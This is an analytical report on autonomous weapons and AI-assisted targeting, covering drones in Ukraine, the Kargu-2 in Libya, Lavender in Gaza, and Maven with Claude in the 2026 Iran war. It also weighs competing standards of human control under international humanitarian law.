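The evidence makes it likely that Russia was testing drones over Zaporizhzhia that could select their own targets. It is a little less certain that the fatal drone was selecting its own target. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, described the deaths more broadly as the first that experts believe Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. By October, the introduction to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua, stated without attribution that the wreckage had shown that the drone chose its target.

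### Whether the drone chose its target

Even if the investigators are right on every point, a person still chose the gas station. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. But Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike".

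Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the gas station, the software only picked the point to hit, and the drone had terminal guidance with no pilot. It could then fall under the exception in the GGE's definition and in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. If the target was a propane tank, the software picked it from a category of objects, and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's test also supports calling it autonomous, because the operator knew where the drone would go but not which object it would strike.

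In their summaries, neither Meduza nor The Insider says what the software was supposed to do if it found no tank at that station. A drone that then crashed or hit the forecourt would be close to an ordinary guided weapon, but one that flew on over the city looking for another tank would plainly be selecting its own targets.

Whatever the answer, the software was searching for tanks or pumps, and nobody has suggested that it recognised and attacked people. The strike therefore did not cross Guterres and Spoljaric's moral red line, and it is consistent with Gisel's statement the following day about the lack of confirmed attacks on human beings. The distinction must seem absurd to the families, but it matters to the treaty talks because a ban confined to weapons that target people would not have covered this drone. The ICRC's second proposal, to limit other autonomous weapons to objects that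 are military by nature, would have ruled out a search for propane tanks at a gas station.

The immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone failed to fly around a building. Piloted drones also hit buildings by accident, and a pilot might have hit this one. But nobody had a link to the drone, so nobody could correct its course or call it off over a residential street.

### Ukraine's own autonomous drones

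The other well-known claim from this war concerns Ukrainian drones and Russian soldiers. On 10 June 2026 the British magazine New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed people in a test two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area".

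Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to his account in dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets on its own. There was no video and no connection of any kind. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him.

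If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under nearly any definition, and they attacked people. The case that they crossed the red line is much clearer than in Zaporizhzhia, but the evidence is much weaker. UNITED24 Media wrote in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. No investigator has produced wreckage, code or a flight log. Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology, so a story about a weapon that kills everything it sees could help his business. But it would be odd to invent such a story at an embassy event when his government says it does not field such weapons.

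Kokhanovskyy's account also leaves the cause of the deaths uncertain, because the drones sent back no video and nobody watched them choose or strike anything. The people who flew over later saw dead soldiers and a damaged truck in a heavily contested area, where artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers. They may have had good reasons for attributing the deaths to the ten quadcopters, but Kokhanovskyy did not give any. Tom's Hardware calls the interview "the most compelling evidence yet" that humans had died at the sole discretion of an AI. That may be true, but the other evidence is weak. Semafor presumably relied on this report when it stated that Ukraine had killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

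New Scientist described the mission as a one-off. One academic the magazine consulted thought the test must have shown that keeping humans involved is more effective militarily. Ukraine may have had other reasons for not repeating it, including the government's own rules.

### What Ukraine permits

Accounts of those rules conflict. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. That cannot be literally true, because the defence ministry was testing and buying AI guidance for that stage. dev.ua, citing New Scientist's industry sources, reports a narrower ban, covering only the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. UNITED24 Media reports that ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets, but also states in the same article that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying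 autonomous weapons.

The narrower version, in which software is allowed to steer a drone into a vehicle that a human has chosen but not to select people to attack, best fits the ministry's statements. This rule might not last, since officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen it.

Fedorov's account is the hardest to reconcile with the official one. Michigan Public (2026) reported his dismissal in mid-July. On 31 July the New York Times published an interview in which he said that Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza, citing the interview, says no deaths had been reported from those attacks. Yet according to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially maintained in August that it fielded no systems able to select and engage targets without human involvement, and the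 ministry wrote in September that a human still decides whether to strike.

Both accounts may be technically true if the ministry does not regard a test as fielding a weapon. But Meduza refers to attacks in Crimea, and attacking an enemy in occupied territory is using the weapon, whatever the army calls it. Fedorov may also have overstated the software's independence, or operators may have assigned each drone a particular truck depot or radar and let it select targets only there. He had been minister until two weeks before, so he was in a position to know, and after leaving office he was free to say more than the ministry would. But he had also staked his reputation on drone technology. His account deserves more weight than Kokhanovskyy's because he had authority over the programme, but it does not indicate that the drones in Crimea were searching for people.

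| Reported case | Who says so | Physical evidence | What the software looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | One Ukrainian drone maker | None published | Anything in the area, including soldiers |
| Russian Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, from May 2026 | Ukrainian officers and investigators | Wreckage, computers and code; reporters saw two drones | Probably propane tanks and fuel pumps |
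| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | The former defence minister | None published | Not stated |

The best evidence concerns weapons aimed at objects, and the only report of software being used to hunt soldiers relies on one man's account. This may reflect what armies are willing to disclose as much as what they do. Ukraine can examine Russian drones that fall on its cities, but the wreckage of Ukrainian drones lies in Russian-held territory, and Russia has published no comparable analysis of the drones in Crimea.

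### Ground robots and the autumn of 2026

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only aerial drones and ground robots, some of them carrying machine guns. Soldiers operated the robots remotely, so the robots were no more autonomous than an FPV drone. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then out of office, launched an "Army of Robots". He wanted a humanoid robot in combat within six months and a Russian position captured without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Neither aim would require a robot to choose whom to shoot. But ground robots depend on their radio links even more than drones do, because they sit low among trees and ruins, so there is the same pressure to make them autonomous.

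According to LB.ua's October interview, soldiers of the same Khartiia brigade had said in March that they were using Bumblebee drones, made by Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google head Eric Schmidt. AI helps the drone distinguish a particular target from a database of targets, lock onto it and guide itself to impact. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. If a Bumblebee can choose from its database without a pilot, the GGE's definition covers it however soldiers use it, and a Russian investigator who recovered one would find recognition code much like the code in Zaporizhzhia.

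LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, and took its headline from his remark that the development of such technology was already impossible to stop.

Late in 2026 the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN published *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's long-range weapons. It traces Russian work on automatic recognition of military vehicles through patents and through correspondence between a drone manufacturer and the defence ministry in Moscow. It reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. The study relies on Ukrainian intelligence for its further claim that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose targets. In August,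 Ukrainian intelligence had reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. That finding needs the same caution as in Zaporizhzhia, because a missile can also steer by matching a camera's view to a stored picture of the ground, as American Tomahawks did in the 1980s.

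## Autonomy and AI targeting in other wars

The AP story in Fortune cited drone use in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan as background to the joint appeal. Armies outside Ukraine are using more drones than they did a few years ago, and the Israeli and US militaries have used software on a large scale to help choose targets. Neither development requires an autonomous weapon. The best-known report of a machine choosing people to attack in a war outside Ukraine is six years old and comes from Libya.

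### Libya, 2020

In 2020 Libya's internationally recognised government, with Turkish support, drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors an arms embargo for the Security Council, wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and fleeing troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

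Journalists noticed the passage a few months later, and several reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. The Panel had not established that. The "or" in the passage leaves open which weapon hit whom. The Panel said the weapons could operate without a data link, but not that any of them had done so on a particular occasion. The passage names no victim and gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 attack, and the sentence about autonomy has no footnote. The Panel's task was to find out who had broken the embargo, so it needed to show that Turkey had delivered the drone, not how soldiers had used it. The pandemic also restricted the Panel's travel, and it visited Libya in November 2020, months after the retreat.

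Some readers also misunderstood a later sentence about "significant casualties". The Panel was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not to his soldiers.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for law students, reprints a 2021 article from The Verge in which two specialists disagreed about the passage. The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a Kargu-2 could work autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that howitzers and long-range rockets were hitting the same troops, so it would be hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

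The drone's capabilities are also uncertain. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised software that could respond to a vehicle or a person. On that basis, the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu described it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) as an anti-personnel weapon that can select human targets. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), was more cautious about the marketing. If the software only provided terminal guidance, the Kargu-2 had more in common with a heat-seeking missile.

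STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish defence official who said that the armed forces' procedure for giving the final order did not allow such an attack. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, and STM had advertised the autonomy it now played down. Still, nobody has produced evidence that contradicts them.

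The same UN report lists the Harpy, a better-understood autonomous weapon, among the arms that reached the government's side. It attracted much less attention, presumably because it attacks radars and armies have had it for decades.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel's army has used at least two programs that recommend targets. The Gospel proposes physical targets such as buildings, and Lavender flags people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary of their findings by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, Lavender had at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they acted as a rubber stamp, often spending only 20 seconds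 on a target and checking little more than that the person was male. Responsible Statecraft adds that the army largely ignored a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

If those figures are right, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held throughout, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The software flagged 37,000 people, but that figure does not show how many of them the army attacked.

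The Israeli military disputed the account in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers' testimony most directly contradicts the last point, though the army may have required independent checks that officers under pressure skipped. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happened without the army's records.

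On either account, Lavender is a decision-support system, because officers approved the targets and the army struck them with separate weapons. But Lavender singled out people, whereas the software over Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would cover the drone but not Lavender. Gisel told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that armies were now creating targets and attacking them faster, which gave the ICRC "great concerns" about how much human control remained.

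### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 6 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East.

Planners used the Maven Smart System, a program built by the US company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one, and the program proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

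Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. CSIS also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the invasion of Iraq. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's own documents, and an exercise that measures speed is weak evidence of how carefully people check targets.

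The commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports. If that is accurate, Maven is also a decision-support system, though closely connected to the weapons, since the same program recommends a target and passes on the order to strike it.

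Press accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic and built into Maven. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking. A later article in The Decoder said Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, but that figure appears to be the number of targets struck. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly but worked more like an interface that helped the operator use Maven's other parts, several of which predate language models.

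Software did not find all 13,000 targets. The US military had been compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran for decades. According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said that more than 4,000 of the targets had emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. AI probably mattered most for those targets, which reviewers would have had the least time to check. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were first identified by software.

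In the worst known error of the campaign, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence missed the change. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but considers AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources said that people had compiled the list and that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images.

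Later leaks support the view that people were mainly at fault. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems did not exchange data. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the targeting platform itself displayed those warnings and people overrode them to save time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

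None of these accounts describes a US weapon that chose its own target in Iran. The most likely candidate would be the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that US forces used in combat for the first time. CENTCOM lists it but doesn't say how it finds its target, and many drones of this type fly to coordinates that a person has entered.

### Drones in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Türk's June speech to the Human Rights Council covered drone attacks in several countries besides Ukraine. BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026), an AFP story, reports that he named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Israel, Lebanon and Myanmar. He gave more detail on Sudan, where long-range drones had killed civilians and destroyed aid convoys and energy infrastructure.

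Drone attacks in Sudan rose by 81 percent between 2024 and 2025, and deaths from them rose by 600 percent, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED that Ford cites. The average attack therefore killed almost four times as many people as a year earlier. Bigger warheads or attacks on more crowded places could explain this increase, and it is not evidence that the drones were selecting targets.

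Türk offered no such evidence for Sudan or the Congo, and the AI-assisted weapons that Reuters reported in Sudan were semi-autonomous. Nothing publicly known gives reason to classify the drones in either country as autonomous weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore do nothing for the people these drones threaten.

### Whether use is growing

The use of drones and targeting software is clearly growing outside Ukraine. The evidence on autonomous weapons is too thin to show a trend, and much depends on what counts as one.

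| What one could count | Data available | What the data do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks | 364 recorded worldwide in 2018, more than 42,000 in 2025 (Vision of Humanity) | Whether a person chose the target |
| Weapons able to select targets | Advertising, embargo records and wreckage | Whether soldiers used that capability |
| Attacks in which a weapon selected the target | A few disputed reports since 2020 | How many attacks nobody reported |
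| People using targeting software | Over 20,000 Maven users in May 2025, perhaps 80,000 a year later (CSIS) | What they use it for |
| Targets that software proposed | 37,000 people flagged in Gaza; no total for Iran | How many the armies attacked as a result |

The first row has the best data, but Russia's war in Ukraine accounts for about four in five of the recorded drone attacks since 2018. The third row matters most for the joint appeal, but a rising number of reports there could mean that more journalists are looking. Reports also become less accurate as others repeat them. Gault, for instance, wrote that Russian drones in Ukraine were "deciding which humans to kill", and linked to the New York Times investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike. A researcher who counted press reports would record an attack on people that the investigators had not alleged.

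Iran was the first large test of Maven in a major war, but the US military had experimented with the technology in Somalia years earlier. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that harm to civilians in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase does not show that the software was to blame.

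The ICRC's statements give a rough idea of how use has changed. In August 2021 it told the GGE, in a statement Rešlová reprints, that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and away from civilians. Five years later Gisel spoke of use in "broader environments". This is an expert's judgement rather than a count, but the change deserves some weight because the ICRC follows these weapons more closely than almost anyone.

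Better counts would be hard to produce, because an attack leaves little evidence of whether a person or a machine chose the target. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". People on the ground cannot see whether a drone has a working radio link. The explosion may destroy its computer, and UNIDIR warns that even examining the components will not always show what a weapon can do.

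Decision-support systems leave even less evidence. Investigators may be able to use missile fragments to identify the type of missile and the army that fired it, but not to determine whether an analyst or a program put the building on the target list. That information is in the attacking army's records. In both Gaza and Minab, most of what the public has learned about how targets were chosen came from people who spoke anonymously.

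## What human control over a weapon requires

Officers approved the targets that software helped to find in Gaza and Iran, and someone chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia as a target. Governments and campaigners use three standards for human control, and whether these people controlled the use of force depends on which standard one applies.

### The rival standards

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be responsible for what a weapon does only if they have this kind of control over it. Article 36 wants states to forbid any weapon or "practice in the use of force" that lacks such control. A practice could include the way an officer works through a list of targets. No treaty defines the phrase "meaningful human control".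 Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, lists five conditions: people know how the weapon works, understand its surroundings, have time to assess the target, have the authority to abort, and bear clear legal responsibility for the result.

The GGE on LAWS has used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the amount of control can vary with the circumstances. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea might need less than a drone over a town. A draft of November 2024 prohibited weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE's draft of December 2025 was weaker, calling the control necessary for complying with international law and listing measures by which states "should" ensure it. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition in its *Statement to CCW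 GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). By the final session in September 2026, the wording was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old version but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before a launch and have no influence afterwards, whereas control suggests some continuing influence, or at least firm limits. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, US diplomats defended their choice of "judgment" by arguing that an operator who pressed a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommended a strike might control its every function and still exercise hardly any judgement. A defence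 bill that a Senate committee finished marking up in June 2026 would put the US phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The US standard permits the most. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence website, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Under it, an army could send a weapon to hunt soldiers for hours with no way to recall it, if the weapon had passed its tests and reviews and the commander judged the attack lawful. The GGE's December draft would ask states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which on a literal reading rules out hunting soldiers, and to fit the weapons with an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism.

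Campaigners would exclude more weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that the GGE had deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Without those words, a weapon run by a neural network might qualify because it had done well in tests, even if nobody could explain why it attacked one truck and not another. A delegate welcomed similar words in the latest text, according to a United Nations transcript from September 2026.

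The US standard covers the widest range of weapons. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance, which the GGE's definition leaves out.

### What control consists of

At the Geneva briefing, Gisel said that IHL requires humans to decide "whether, when and where to use force", according to the UN Information Service. To do that, they have to understand what a weapon's sensors will match, how often the weapon errs, and how it behaves when it encounters something unfamiliar. The GGE's draft therefore calls on states to provide realistic simulations, training, and interfaces that operators can understand. It also calls on them to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning in flight, because the operator's knowledge of its behavior would then be out of date.

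People also have to know the place where the weapon will operate, and that knowledge goes out of date. Limits on area and duration confine the weapon to the place and period the commander knows about, and they matter even if the weapon is very accurate. For example, a drone might mistake one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, with each error independent of the others. If it flies over a road for five minutes and sees 20 civilian trucks, it has a 2 percent chance of mistaking at least one. If it searches a whole district for six hours and sees 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent, unless it finds a real target first.

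Limits on the type of target reduce the number of things the weapon can confuse with a target. Limits on force, such as a smaller warhead or a cap on the number of attacks, reduce the damage from a mistake but don't make mistakes less likely.

The last component is the ability to intervene. The GGE's draft asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. These are not equivalent, because a timer set to end a search after 20 minutes would not stop the weapon from attacking a soldier who surrenders after ten.

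### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and journalists often describe human control in terms of a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated. Tan roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones.

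These terms describe when a person can act, but not whether he has the time or information to act well. A sailor supervising a Phalanx is on the loop, but may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake. An officer in the loop who approves a strike every few seconds may have less influence over who dies than a captain who fires a missile he cannot recall into a stretch of sea he knows contains only one warship.

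### Why approval may not be control

Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended actions, and others had only the gauges. On problems the computer failed to report, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were reliable.

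Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Participants briefly saw aerial images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

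Most of these participants were not soldiers, and their mistakes harmed no one. Trained officers may do better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying military aircraft. They found that over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training is worthwhile, but a trained officer still needs time to check the system's output.

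The average time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. If one person at a time had reviewed 1,000 targets over those 24 hours, each target would have received about 86 seconds. With ten reviewers always on duty, each would have received a little over 14 minutes. Planners had compiled many of the targets years earlier, so the real figures could be very different. But 86 seconds is hardly enough to open a satellite image, check its date and compare it with a newer one, while 14 minutes might be. That sort of check might have saved the school in Minab.

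A hurried reviewer is still better than none. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and officers accept wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did. The officers would catch 35 of the errors and approve the other 65. Calling this "human control" would be misleading, but without the officers, all 100 errors would go through.

### Testing the standards

A drone that loses its radio link by design is a hard case for all of them. If it flies behind the front to look for supply trucks, as Fedorov wanted, and nobody can reach it there, it fails Jaura's test because nobody can abort the attack. Taken strictly, that test would also exclude artillery shells, which no one can call back either. The better objection to the drone is that it selects its target after contact is lost, whereas a gunner chooses where a shell will land before firing it.

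Whether the drone meets the GGE's standard depends on whether people can, in some situations, exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. In den Bosch put this question to delegates, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, the drone could qualify with a narrow target profile, a small search area and a timer. The US standard already permits the drone, subject to testing and the commander's judgement.

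The result is almost the opposite for an officer who approves a machine's list in a few seconds per name. The GGE's standard does not apply to him, because the software is a decision-support system. The July 2024 draft would have included weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which Article 36 supported as a way to close loopholes, but the December 2025 draft has no such sentence. Campaigners would say the officer lacks meaningful control. By the US diplomats' argument, he exercises hardly any judgement, but their directive concerns weapons and probably does not cover a separate program that compiles lists for piloted aircraft.

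### Control before launch

The article in War on the Rocks argues instead that the important human judgement comes when someone authorises force, before deploying a weapon. It argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. It adds that US forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, so a weapon that depends on a link might not work.

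The Pentagon's rules spread this judgement over several stages. Engineers must show that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions, and people who authorise or operate it must act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, according to a Department of Defense summary. The directive also requires confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. Engineers who spend months on a design may prevent more mistakes than an exhausted operator who has a few seconds to judge a blurred picture.

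This argument is convincing for a short flight into a small area the commander knows well. It is weaker for a long search, because testers can only try conditions they have thought of, and the commander knows only what was true at launch. A weapon can be designed to attack only tanks, but nobody launching it at noon can know whether a tank's crew will have surrendered by six. Much of the disagreement is about how much time and ground one launch decision should cover, which all three phrases leave open.

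### The Shenzhen talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the last, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

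The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single truck, while the others might cover only the start of a campaign, after which thousands of drones could choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person who only switches on an autonomous weapon is still involved in what it does.

The Chinese government published its account on the day of the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military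 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The United States and China have been more precise before, about a single decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. In September 2026, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could be useful if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong ship, but it would not decide who had to approve the attack.

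Even a written text might have hidden a disagreement. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that Chinese and American experts had tried to write a shared glossary of AI terms in unofficial talks but had not finished it. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use.

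## Whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war

Governments want human control over weapons largely so that attacks comply with IHL. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States is not. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. In their joint appeal, which the United Nations published in full, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of practices that would "erode the protections" of IHL, but they did not say which rules autonomous weapons would break.

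### Who has to comply

In 2019 the UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". The United States quoted this sentence in a 2024 submission to the UN, arguing that people easily make the mistake of thinking the weapon itself must obey the law. Homing missiles do not judge whether an attack is lawful, and on the US view autonomous weapons do not need to either, as long as a commander can use them lawfully.

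The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also places the duty on people but draws a stricter conclusion. Because the people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know what it will strike, they have to make sure in advance that every strike it could make, across the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counters that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object about to be hit, and nobody knows which object that is when the weapon is activated. Some of the checking therefore has to happen later, and the software does it if no human is involved by then. Sari argues that anyone who reserves all legal assessments for humans ought to conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe.

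The disagreement matters less for some weapons than for others. The Harpy identifies an enemy radar by its signal, which is also what defines the category of target, so its crew can settle most of the legal questions before launch. Sari compares it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. If an air force sent such a weapon to search an area for artillery, the software would have to classify each vehicle by its appearance, which is only a proxy for what makes it a lawful target.

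### Telling military targets from civilian ones

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. When in doubt, armies must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not being used to help the enemy's forces (Article 52).

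A machine may only need to recognise a shape or a sound to attack a tank or a warship. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article defending autonomous weapons, argues that in wars between regular armies distinction is often a simple matter of object recognition, and that machines can already tell whether clothing matches an enemy uniform.

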